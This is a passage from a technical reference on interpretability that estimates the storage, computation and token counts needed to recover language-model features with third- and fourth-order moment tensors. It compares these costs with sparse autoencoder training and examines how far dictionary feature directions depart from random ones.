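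The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that feature frequencies fall more slowly than word frequencies, with an exponent of 0.5. If the weights are $1/\sqrt j$ and there are 34 million features, about 41,000 pass without subtraction, and perfect subtraction raises this only to about 134,000. Removing the common features helps less in this case because rare ones make up more of the clutter. The strength of the features also matters because the weight contains the cube of the coefficient, so a feature that is ten times stronger than another can be a thousand times rarer and have the same weight.

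Fourth cumulants are less sensitive to unequal weights if the tensor is exact. The fourth-order algorithm by Ma and colleagues does not require vectors of equal length, and its guarantee covers up to $d^2/10$ directions with a small random perturbation, or 6.7 million at a width of 8,192. But the weakest feature determines how much error in the tensor the algorithm can tolerate.

When the number of features exceeds the limit, third moments can still recover the common features while losing the rare ones. A set of 34 million features is 45 times larger than $d^{3/2}$ at this width. If all the features have equal weights, the heuristic predicts that an efficient method would recover none of them. If the $j$th feature has a weight and frequency proportional to $1/j$, perfect subtraction would recover about 2% of the features, but these would account for 79% of all feature occurrences. The 671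 features that need no subtraction would account for 40%. Third moments could then be used to check the common latents of a dictionary far above the limit, provided that those latents seldom co-occur.

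## How much data, memory and computation would a moment tensor need?

A third-order moment tensor for a large language model fits on ordinary disks. A fourth-order tensor often does not, but some algorithms can work directly from the activations without building it. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the fastest known algorithm with a guarantee for ranks near $d^{3/2}$ is impractical at these widths. Rare features also need a lot of data. A feature ten times rarer needs about a hundred times as many tokens.

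### Storage

An order-3 moment tensor has $d^3$ entries, but rearranging the indices does not change the value, so nearly every value appears six times, or 24 times at order 4. The table assumes 4 bytes per entry and was calculated for this reference.

| Width | Order 3, all entries | Order 3, distinct entries | Order 4, all entries | Order 4, distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 275 GB | 46 GB | 1.1 PB | 47 TB |
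| 8,192 | 2.2 TB | 367 GB | 18 PB | 751 TB |
| 12,288 | 7.4 TB | 1.2 TB | 91 PB | 3.8 PB |

SAE developers already store more data than an order-3 tensor would take. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB to store 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 PiB for the whole of Gemma Scope. The full order-3 tensor at that model's width of 3,584 takes 184 GB, about 600 times less than the activations from that one place. Activations take more space with every token and the tensor doesn't, so the full tensor is smaller once there are more than $d^2$ tokens, which is 12.8 million at this width.

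In principle, one could add each token's products to a running total and then discard the activation. Lieberum and colleagues kept their activations so they could retrain SAEs with different settings. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. With only a running total, one also couldn't remove unusual tokens later, which matters a great deal for high moments.

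### Working without the tensor

Many algorithms never need the individual entries of the tensor, only its products with vectors. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*, point out that one can calculate these directly from the samples. For activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with their mean subtracted, multiplying the order-3 tensor by a vector $u$ twice gives

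$$T(u,u,\cdot) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \langle x_l, u\rangle^2\, x_l .$$

The calculation averages the activations, weighting each by the square of its inner product with $u$. It needs about $4d$ arithmetic operations per token and almost no memory beyond the activations.

This product is the main step of tensor power iteration, which replaces $u$ with $T(u,u,\cdot)$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The new vector is a sum of the feature directions, each weighted in proportion to the square of its overlap with the old vector, so a feature direction soon dominates if $u$ starts close to it.

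The order-4 version is just as easy to compute. It cubes the inner product instead of squaring it, and must also remove the Gaussian part of the fourth moment. This is simple if the activations are whitened, meaning a linear transformation has made their covariance the identity matrix, because the Gaussian part of the product is then $3u$. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) describes this step as part of FastICA, a popular algorithm for independent component analysis.

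Jennrich's algorithm needs only two $d \times d$ matrices, not the whole tensor. Each matrix takes 67 MB at width 4,096, but the algorithm recovers at most $d$ directions. Tensor decomposition would become useful closer to $d^{3/2}$ directions, and the algorithms that get there use much larger objects. Ding and colleagues keep $r$ eigenvectors of length $d^3$, which would take 72 PB at width 4,096 and $r = d^{3/2}$ if stored explicitly (this reference's own calculation).

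### Running time

The $d^{6.05}$ running time that Ding and colleagues proved looks almost feasible if taken literally. The table compares it with SAE training at width 4,096, using this report's own estimates. The SAE estimate uses the common rule of six operations per weight per training example, and the estimates that involve data assume 8 billion tokens.

| Task | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
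| Train an SAE with 131,072 latents | $5 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Add up the distinct entries of the order-3 tensor | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Add up the distinct entries of the order-4 tensor | $2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Decompose an order-3 tensor, taking $d^{6.05}$ literally | $7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| The same decomposition with ordinary matrix multiplication, $d^{7.5}$ | $1 \times 10^{27}$ |

The SAE needs little computation. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE of this size takes 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's machine-learning processors. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

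If $d^{6.05}$ is taken literally as the number of operations, it is about 140 times the computation the SAE needs and about 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, which is usually estimated at $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. But $d^{6.05}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and a single factor of $(\ln d)^2$ would multiply it by 69.

The exponent also depends on the best theoretical algorithms for multiplying rectangular matrices. Nobody uses these algorithms in practice, because they are faster than ordinary multiplication only for extremely large matrices. Ordinary multiplication would raise the exponent to about 7.5, and the computation to roughly 4,000 times that used to train GPT-3. Ding and colleagues call their running time practical, which is fair compared with sum-of-squares methods, but not at the width of a large language model.

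SAE training scales much better. According to Templeton and colleagues, the computation it needs at a fixed width grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. The computation per latent per step grows only in proportion to the width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the computation for an SAE with the same number of latents and tokens, whereas $d^{6.05}$ grows by a factor of 66.

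Almost all the computation in tensor decomposition goes into finding a starting point. Ding and colleagues note that power iteration can recover all $r$ components in about $r d^3$ operations, up to logarithmic factors, if it is given a vector with some real correlation with each component. At width 4,096 and $r = d^{3/2}$, that is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, far fewer than training the SAE takes.

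### How sampling error depends on the method

Ding and colleagues' algorithm takes an exact tensor as input, but a tensor estimated from activations contains sampling error. For whitened activations, a typical entry averaged over $N$ tokens is off by about $1/\sqrt N$. The effect of these errors depends on how an algorithm combines the entries.

The Frobenius norm of the error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all entries. Chen and Sanz-Alonso (2026) show in *Sharp Frobenius-Norm Concentration for Sample Moment Tensors* that this norm is about $d^{k/2}/\sqrt N$ for a whitened tensor of order $k$. Their bound holds for sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are roughly no heavier than a bell curve's, and it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor for that class.

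To recover features, however, we do not need every entry to be accurate. It is enough that the average of $\langle x, v\rangle^k$ is accurate for every unit vector $v$. For this error, Al-Ghattas, Chen and Sanz-Alonso (2025), in *Sharp concentration of simple random tensors*, prove a much smaller bound of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{d^{k/2}}{N}.$$

The second term comes from single tokens. A whitened activation has length about $\sqrt d$. If $v$ points exactly along one token's activation, that token alone adds about $d^{k/2}/N$ to the average. Al-Ghattas and colleagues use such a direction to prove that the term is unavoidable for Gaussian data.

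This smaller bound is enough for an exhaustive search over directions. Efficient algorithms rearrange the tensor into a matrix and are sensitive to a larger error, which is about $d^{k/4}/\sqrt N$ by the noise heuristic behind $d^{3/2}$. The next table gives the number of tokens that would reduce each error to 0.1 for an order-3 tensor at width 8,192. The figures are this reference's own calculation and ignore constants.

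| Error that matters | Size at order 3 | Tokens for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole tensor | $d^{3/2}/\sqrt N$ | 55 trillion |
| For efficient algorithms (heuristic) | $d^{3/4}/\sqrt N$ | 74 million |
| For exhaustive search | $\sqrt{d/N} + d^{3/2}/N$ | 10 million |

We therefore don't need enough data to estimate the whole tensor accurately. But the error target of 0.1 is arbitrary. The error has to be small compared with the feature's term, which can be far below 0.1 for a rare feature.

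### Sample sizes with exactly d features

Auddy and Yuan worked out how much data independent component analysis needs when there are exactly $d$ features. In principle, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate the directions with error $\varepsilon$, and no method can succeed with fewer. They also prove that algorithms expressible as low-degree polynomials need about $d^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and give an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about that many. At width 8,192 and an error of 10%, this is about 820,000 samples in principle and 67 million for the efficient algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

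Like Wein's theorem, the proven lower bound is not very informative at real widths. It rules out low-degree algorithms only when the number of samples is below a constant times $d^2/(\ln d)^{10}$. At width 8,192, $(\ln d)^{10}$ is about 3.5 billion, so $d^2/(\ln d)^{10}$ is less than one (this reference's own substitution). The evidence for $d^2$ sample scaling at this width is that it matches the best known efficient algorithm.

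Auddy and Yuan also show that a common approach, choosing the direction with the largest sample kurtosis, fails even with unlimited computing power. With far fewer than $d^2$ samples, the chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to every true direction, again because of the influence of single samples. A direction that points at one sample gets a contribution of about $d^2/N$ from it, so with $N = d^2/100$ its sample kurtosis is about 100, whatever the true value.

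They avoid this by replacing the plain average with a robust one that limits the influence of extreme values. But to reach $d/\varepsilon^2$, their method must compute this average for a number of directions that grows exponentially with $d$. Their efficient method also uses improved averages, but it still needs about $d^2$ samples to find a starting point. From there it reaches the best possible accuracy.

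These results assume that the kurtosis of each coefficient is bounded. A rare on/off feature has a kurtosis of about $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which it is present. If $p$ is one in ten million, the kurtosis is about ten million, so the constants in the theorems could be very different. The results also don't cover superposition, which needs more than $d$ features.

### Sample sizes for sparse, overcomplete features

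Anandkumar and colleagues studied a model closer to the one behind SAEs. It has $r$ features in random directions, each independently present with probability $s/r$, so that $s$ are active on average. Given a good starting point for each feature, fourth moments can recover the directions from about

$$\max\left\{\, s r,\; \frac{s^2 r^2}{d^3} \right\}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, if $r$ is well below $d^2$. With $s = 1$ and $r$ below $d^3$, this is about $r$ samples, barely enough to see each feature once. If all features are always active, it rises to at least $r^2$.

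The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features. For $r$ = 34 million, $s = 100$ and an assumed width of 8,192, the formula gives 3.4 billion tokens, which is about the size of real SAE training sets. But 34 million is about half of $d^2$ at this width, so it is at or beyond the limit of what the theorem covers.

Without a starting point, the guarantees are much weaker and cover only numbers of features proportional to $d$. For ordinary independent component analysis, in which features are not sparse, Anandkumar and colleagues' guarantee requires about $r^3$ samples and a number of random starts that grows very quickly with $r/d$.

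An SAE could supply the starting points. The test proposed here is to take each latent's direction as $u$, apply a few steps of power iteration with fourth moments, and check whether the direction stays close to where it started. A literature search up to October 2026 found no published example of this test. One step for every latent takes about $4dm$ operations per token, roughly a third of the computation needed to train the SAE on the same token.

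Fourth moments are much better suited to this test than third moments. Because the features are not exactly perpendicular, power iteration misses the true directions even with perfect moments. Anandkumar and colleagues give this error as about $\sqrt r/d$ for third moments and $\sqrt r/d^{3/2}$ for fourth moments. With 34 million features at width 8,192, the errors are about 71% and 0.8%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

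A latent that passed the test would have support from a statistic that SAE training does not use directly. But the test could not find features the SAE had missed, and correlated features could still pull the iteration towards a blend. It is also unknown whether latents are close enough to true features to serve as starting points.

### Tokens needed for a rare feature

The following heuristic, which is this reference's own, estimates how many tokens an efficient method needs to find one rare feature without a good starting point. It assumes whitened activations, random directions, and $s$ equally strong features active on each token, and it ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

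A whitened activation has a squared length of about $d$. If $s$ nearly perpendicular features share this equally, each has a strength of $\sqrt{d/s}$. A feature present on a fraction $p$ of tokens then has a weight of about $p\,(d/s)^{3/2}$ in the order-3 tensor. An efficient method needs this weight to exceed the error of $d^{3/4}/\sqrt N$, which gives

$$N > \frac{s^3}{p^2\, d^{3/2}} .$$

At order 4, the weight is $p\,(d/s)^2$ and the error is $d/\sqrt N$, so the requirement becomes

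$$N > \frac{s^4}{p^2\, d^2} .$$

For exhaustive search, we can use the bound of Al-Ghattas and colleagues instead. The next table shows the results at width 8,192 with 100 active features.

| Feature present on | Order 3, efficient | Order 3, exhaustive | Order 4, efficient | Order 4, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{8}$ | $1 \times 10^{7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{8}$ | $1 \times 10^{8}$ |
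| 3 tokens in a million | $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{9}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 1 token in 10 million | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ | $1 \times 10^{11}$ |

The middle row is the frequency each of 34 million features would have if all were equally common. The last row is the frequency at which a feature would appear about once in the sample Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents.

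The order-4 formulas agree with the theorems where they overlap. If there are $d$ features and all are always active ($s = d$ and $p = 1$), the efficient formula gives $d^2$, which matches Auddy and Yuan's figure. The exhaustive column matches Anandkumar and colleagues' formula when $p = s/r$. Their good starting point plays the same role as the exhaustive search.

The results depend heavily on the number of active features, $s$. Templeton and colleagues report only that fewer than 300 latents were active on average. With $s = 300$ instead of 100, the efficient order-3 figures rise by a factor of 27 and the order-4 figures by 81. With $s = 50$, the lower setting in *Qwen-Scope*, they fall by factors of 8 and 16. Order 4 needs less data than order 3 when $s$ is below $\sqrt d$, which is about 91 at this width.

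The factor $1/p^2$ appears because a moment tensor averages over all tokens, including those where the feature is absent. A feature that is ten times rarer has a tenth of the weight, and reducing random error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tokens. So a rarer feature needs more occurrences as well as more text. Estimating third moments takes about 450,000 occurrences of the feature in the middle row and 13 million of the feature in the last row.

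The data used for SAEs grows more slowly. Templeton and colleagues found that, as the available computation increased, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, which is proportional to the amount of data. Since the number of live latents needed for a concept is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency $p$, this suggests that the training data for an SAE grows no faster than $1/p$. However, these settings were chosen to minimize loss, which does not guarantee that the SAE finds the feature.

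### More data does not remove the rank limit

Sampling error adds to the clutter from other features, which would be present even in a perfect tensor. If feature $j$ has weight $\kappa_j$, the two sources together give the condition

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{d^3}\sum_j \kappa_j^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa_i^2}{d^{3/2}}$$

for recovering feature $i$ from third moments. More tokens reduce only the first term. With 34 million equally common features at width 8,192, the second term alone is too large, so even the 150 billion tokens in the table would not let an efficient method recover any of them from third moments. Fourth moments might do so, since 34 million is below $d^2$.

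By contrast, sampling is hardly a problem when the number of equally common features is at the rank limit of $d^{3/2}$. Each of the 741,000 features is present on about one token in 7,400, so the formula gives a requirement of only about 74 million tokens. Rank is therefore the tighter limit if features are equally common.

The two limits are closer together if feature frequencies fall off with rank as word frequencies do. With 34 million such features and 100 active on an average token, the 741,000th most common feature is present on about one token in 130,000. Finding it would take about 24 billion tokens, even if the algorithm had already perfectly removed all the more common features. A training set of 16 billion tokens would be enough to find features down to roughly the 600,000th. Collecting much more data than this would gain little at order 3.

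### Published training sets

SAE training sets differ greatly in size. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary. For Qwen-Scope, Alibaba Cloud sampled 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest dictionaries, 16 billion for those with a million latents, and 8 billion for the rest. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a dataset of activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which covered 3 billion tokens and took up about 33 TB after compression. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for smaller models.

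Solving the token formula for feature frequency gives the rarest feature that efficient third-moment recovery could find with the same data. The table assumes 100 active features and does not apply the rank limit. It uses the commonly quoted width for Kimi K2.

| Model | Width | Training tokens | Rarest feature within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.5 billion | 1 token in 11,000 |
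| Gemma 2 9B, smallest dictionaries | 3,584 | 4 billion | 1 token in 29,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7,168 | 3 billion | 1 token in 43,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, largest dictionaries | 3,584 | 16 billion | 1 token in 59,000 |

If the frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma, a dictionary with a million live latents would tend to cover concepts that occur once in a million tokens. A concept this rare appears about 16,000 times in the SAE's 16 billion training tokens. An efficient third-moment method would need about 4.7 trillion tokens to find it, nearly 300 times as many.

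Goodfire collected 14,000 activations per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, ten such machines would need about 12 days for 150 billion tokens, which a well-funded group could manage, but about 30 years for the 140 trillion tokens in the last row of the previous table.

### Heavy tails and uneven activations

Real activations violate the assumptions behind these estimates, and most of the violations increase the amount of data needed.

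A few unusually long activations can greatly increase the number of tokens needed to estimate a moment tensor. Suppose that one token in a thousand has an activation ten times as long as the others, and that these long activations point in many directions. Products of three coordinates are then 1,000 times larger on those tokens, and the squares of those products are a million times larger. The sampling variance, and with it the number of tokens needed, rises about 1,000-fold at order 3 and about 100,000-fold at order 4 (this reference's own calculation).

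*Qwen-Scope* reports finding activations with extremely large norms, most often on the first token of a sequence in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and filtering them out before training. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. A moment method could remove the same tokens, or use robust averages like those of Auddy and Yuan. But strict filtering could also remove tokens on which a rare feature is especially strong, which contribute most to the feature's weight.

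Features also differ in strength. A feature half as strong as the others has an eighth of the weight at order 3, so it needs 64 times as many tokens, or 256 times as many at order 4. These differences in strength could easily matter more than the choice between third and fourth moments.

The variance of real activations is also uneven across directions. The bound of Al-Ghattas and colleagues replaces the width by an effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If half of the variance lies in one direction, the effective rank is only 2, and the error bound is small relative to that direction. If the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other 8,191 directions, a typical third moment there is about 740,000 times smaller, so the same error could hide it. Whitening puts all directions on the same scale, but it requires an accurate covariance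 matrix. Anandkumar and colleagues note that it also makes the required sample size depend on how close the feature directions are to being redundant.

Finally, the theorems assume independent samples, but neighbouring tokens come from the same text. If a feature stays active for 20 tokens in a row, those 20 activations may carry little more information than one, so the required number of tokens could be up to 20 times larger. Shuffling the activations, as Lieberum and colleagues do, helps SAE training but does not make the tokens independent. Taking fewer tokens from each of many more documents would reduce the problem, but would require running the language model on much more text.

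## How far from random are the feature directions?

The directions in trained dictionaries are clearly not random. Latents with related meanings point in similar directions, and some groups of latents share a subspace of only a few dimensions. It is harder to tell how much of this structure exists in the model, because SAE training can create clusters that aren't in the model and hide real ones.

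### Cosines between random directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If we choose coordinates so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the typical size of the cosine is $1/\sqrt d$. At a width of 4,096 this is 1/64, or 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees.

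In a large set, some pairs are closer than this by chance. A set of 34 million directions contains about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ pairs. Their cosines nearly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so the earlier formula for the largest of $N$ Gaussian draws, $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations, applies here too. The largest cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2 \ln (5.6 \times 10^{14})}}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{8.24}{64} \approx 0.13 .$$

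Even the closest pair would be more than 82 degrees apart. Replacing the number of pairs in the formula with the number of directions gives the cosine between a typical direction and its nearest neighbour. The table, calculated for this reference, applies both formulas to dictionary sizes that come up below.

| Width | Random directions | Typical pair | Typical nearest neighbour | Closest pair of all |
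|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.036 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2,304 | 262,144 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

He et al. checked the last column by simulation. At width 4,096, the largest cosine was 0.09 among 32,768 random directions and 0.10 among 131,072, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 from the formula. The table's values are therefore slightly too high, which makes them a cautious threshold for calling a measured cosine non-random.

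### Clusters of related meanings

Early evidence of clusters came from the neighbours of single latents. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents closest to their Golden Gate Bridge latent respond to other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and latents for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. They also found separate clusters for weakened immune systems, specific diseases and vaccines around a latent for immunology.

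He and colleagues measured how similar the latents are in one such cluster in Llama 3.1 8B. They started from a latent that responds to harmful historical events and collected the most similar latents from three dictionaries trained on the same layer, 36 in all. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. The least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28, nearly three times the largest they found among random directions.

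A cosine of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees. If every pair in the cluster had exactly this cosine, each direction would consist of a shared part of length 0.53 and an individual part of length 0.85, with all these parts perpendicular to one another (this reference's own calculation). The latents are therefore much closer together than random directions would be, but most of each direction is specific to that latent. This is only one cluster, which He and colleagues chose as an illustration, and some of its 36 latents may be the same feature found in more than one dictionary.

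Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were substantially higher than for random directions, but few were close to 1, so near-duplicates are uncommon in these dictionaries.

Some of the SAEs contained between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one dictionary of 262,144 latents, Michaud and colleagues checked these neighbours on more than 250 million tokens and found that all were dead, so the near-duplicates there seem to be leftovers of training. Many of the live partners respond to single digits or single letters, which Michaud and colleagues could not explain.

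The type of SAE probably affects the result. In an SAE they trained on Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful share of latents had a very close neighbour. They point out that these may be duplicates, since that SAE's sparsity penalty does little to discourage two latents from representing the same feature.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one latent often becomes several more specific ones that point in similar directions, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

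The two larger dictionaries have about 2.7 and 11.4 times as many live latents as the smallest (calculated for this reference from the published shares of dead latents). San Francisco's share of the live latents therefore stayed roughly constant. If this were true of every topic, the larger dictionaries would only divide the same topics more finely.

But larger dictionaries also contain new topics. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a latent for Brexit in the larger dictionary, while the closest match in the smaller ones was a general latent for historical movements. Neither group measured how many of the added latents are new topics and how many are splits.

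The main objection to reading splitting as a fact about the model is that splitting can lower the SAE's training loss. Dorrell makes this argument about SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients. Suppose a token activates two latents with perpendicular directions, each with coefficient 1. The penalty is proportional to 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions would produce the same reconstruction with a coefficient of $\sqrt 2$, which reduces the penalty by about 30%. If the SAE has latents to spare, adding one for this combination lowers the loss, whether or not the model treats the combination as a unit.

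The new latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the two old ones, so training can produce a tight cluster from perpendicular features. Dorrell shows that, without a limit on dictionary size, one optimal solution has a separate latent for every data point, or fewer if several data points lie on the same ray from the bias vector. An idealised SAE stops splitting features only when it has no more latents to use or no more data points to separate.

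This pressure distorts the angle between features when they occur together, but it does not act on all pairs of latents. Dorrell derives which cosines between two latents are compatible with an optimal dictionary, and these depend on the values one latent takes while the other is off. If two features are sparse and independent, every cosine is compatible, so the SAE can reproduce whatever angle the model uses.

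Training also creates the pairs of opposite latents described earlier, with cosines near −1. Dorrell derives this for data that vary along a single line. The optimal SAE uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. Earlier experiments that Dorrell cites found such pairs among frequently active latents in SAEs for Gemma 2. In those experiments, changing only the SAE, so that it could use negative coefficients, removed the pairs.

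### Hierarchies

Many concepts form hierarchies, but SAEs are poorly suited to revealing them through the angles between latents. Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary cannot keep both "dog" and "labrador" if there is any nonzero angle between their directions.

Feature absorption is one way an SAE avoids the forbidden pair. A latent for words that start with S stays off on the word "short" because a latent for "short" encodes the first letter instead. The general latent then misses some S words for no conceptual reason. Leaving the specific feature out of the dictionary also causes distortion. If "labrador" has no latent of its own, an optimal dictionary mixes its direction into the "dog" latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model.

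The effect on measured angles can be large. Suppose, in an example constructed for this reference, that a model uses three perpendicular directions of equal strength for "dog", "labrador" and "poodle". The activation on a labrador token is the sum of the dog and labrador directions, and on a poodle token the sum of the dog and poodle directions. An SAE with one latent per breed would learn these two sums, which have a cosine of 0.5. Its dictionary would then contain a cluster of dog latents even though the model's own directions are perpendicular. The cosine would be 0.28, the value He and colleagues measured, if the dog direction were 62% as strong as the breed directions.

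Clusters of specific latents are therefore weak evidence that the model's own directions are clustered, and better evidence that the concepts each occur together with something they share. This distinction matters less for a comparison with tensor decomposition, because the moment tensor also contains a term for the sum of the dog and labrador directions, as the discussion of third moments showed. Both methods would find the clustered sums even if the underlying features were perpendicular.

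Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of data points rather than starting from directions. They ask how well the set that activates a latent matches the set a person has in mind. Splitting, absorption and hierarchy then become relations between sets, and one latent can correspond to several concepts, or vice versa. This fits the theory above. Two latents can be related as general and specific through the tokens that activate them, whatever the angle between their directions.

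Studying activations directly, without an SAE, would give better evidence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) cites studies that found hierarchical representations in genomics models and in models that process images and text, but those findings do not settle how hierarchies are arranged in a language model.

### Directions confined to a subspace

Clusters change the angles between a latent and its nearest neighbors. A dictionary can also be non-random because its directions are concentrated in part of the space, which affects the angle between an average pair more than clusters do.

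*The Geometry of Concepts* reported this kind of crowding in 2024. It treated the latents' directions as a cloud of points and measured the variance along each principal axis, given by the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix. The eigenvalues followed a power law, which was steepest in the model's middle layers. If the directions were random, the cloud would be almost round, and in a dictionary 32 times as large as the width, the largest eigenvalue would be only about twice the smallest (this reference's own calculation).

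A power law can matter a lot or very little, depending on how steep it is. If the eigenvalues at width 4,096 fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt i$, where $i$ is the rank of the axis, the typical cosine would rise only from 0.016 to 0.024. If they fell in proportion to $1/i$, it would rise to 0.14, so a typical pair would be closer than the closest pair among 34 million random directions. (These are illustrations made for this reference, not measured slopes.)

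Small clusters hardly affect the average squared cosine. In a dictionary of 131,072 random directions at width 4,096, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to about 32. Twenty-three neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.28, would add only 1.8 to that sum.

*The Geometry of Concepts* also found structure at smaller scales. Latents for mathematics and code occupied their own region of the space. Some groups of four latents formed approximate parallelograms after the researchers removed directions irrelevant to the meaning. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The directions to the four corners of a parallelogram span at most three dimensions, instead of the four that random directions would span.

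Nelson and colleagues measured how much the directions of the 80 latents that respond most strongly to an input overlap, and they included a control. For each latent, they summed the squared cosines between its direction and the other 79, then averaged these sums over the 80 latents. Their results can be compared directly with the value for random directions at their width of 768, which should be about $79/768 = 0.103$ (this reference's own calculation).

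| Data | Type of SAE | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | Standard TopK | 0.098 |
| Synthetic, random directions | Stronger encoder and overlap penalty | 0.102 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | Standard TopK | 0.120 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | Negative coefficients and overlap penalty | 0.095 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | Stronger encoder and overlap penalty | 0.230 |
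| Pythia-160M | Standard TopK | 0.183 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative coefficients and overlap penalty | 0.114 |

The synthetic data with random directions are the control. Their features were independent apart from a limit on how many could be active at once, and the SAEs trained on them had almost exactly the overlap of random directions. SAE training therefore does not add overlap by itself, so the value of 0.183 for Pythia must reflect something in the activations, perhaps clustered directions or features that occur together.

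An overlap of 0.183 is what 80 random directions would have in about 430 dimensions. The typical cosine between a pair of directions is 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions in the full 768 dimensions. This is a modest departure from randomness among latents that respond to the same input. Latents that never respond together may overlap less.

A dictionary that looks close to random can reconstruct Pythia's activations almost as well, but this doesn't show that the model's features are nearly random. When Nelson and colleagues penalised overlap during training, it fell to 0.114, and the reconstruction error rose only from 0.177 to 0.179. The same penalty gave an overlap of 0.095 on the synthetic data with clustered directions, again with little increase in error. The true overlap there was probably near 0.23, the value for the SAE with the stronger encoder, which had by far the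 lowest error. The standard TopK SAE missed about half of this overlap even without a penalty.

An SAE can therefore turn perpendicular features into a cluster if they occur together, or make clustered features look almost random. We can't determine which geometry is right from good reconstruction or good test scores, as with the nearly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues.

One could separate the two explanations better by training an SAE on synthetic activations generated from random directions, with the features switching on and off in the same pattern as a real SAE's latents. If the new SAE had the same nearest-neighbour cosines and overlap as the original, co-occurrence alone would be enough to explain them. None of these studies includes this experiment.

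### Features that fill curves and surfaces

Some of the best evidence of non-random structure does not depend on SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in only one quantity, such as a temperature, an age or a day of the week, and applied principal component analysis to the activations at layer 19. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds. Days of the week formed a loop, confirming a 2024 result, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

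If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, their directions fit in two dimensions. Measured from the circle's centre, the cosine is 0.62 between adjacent days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart (calculated for this reference). A set of random directions in thousands of dimensions does not contain such a group.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these shapes. They moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the positions affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the curve is the basic unit, because separate features for Wednesday and Thursday could also produce a smooth change if one faded out as the other faded in.

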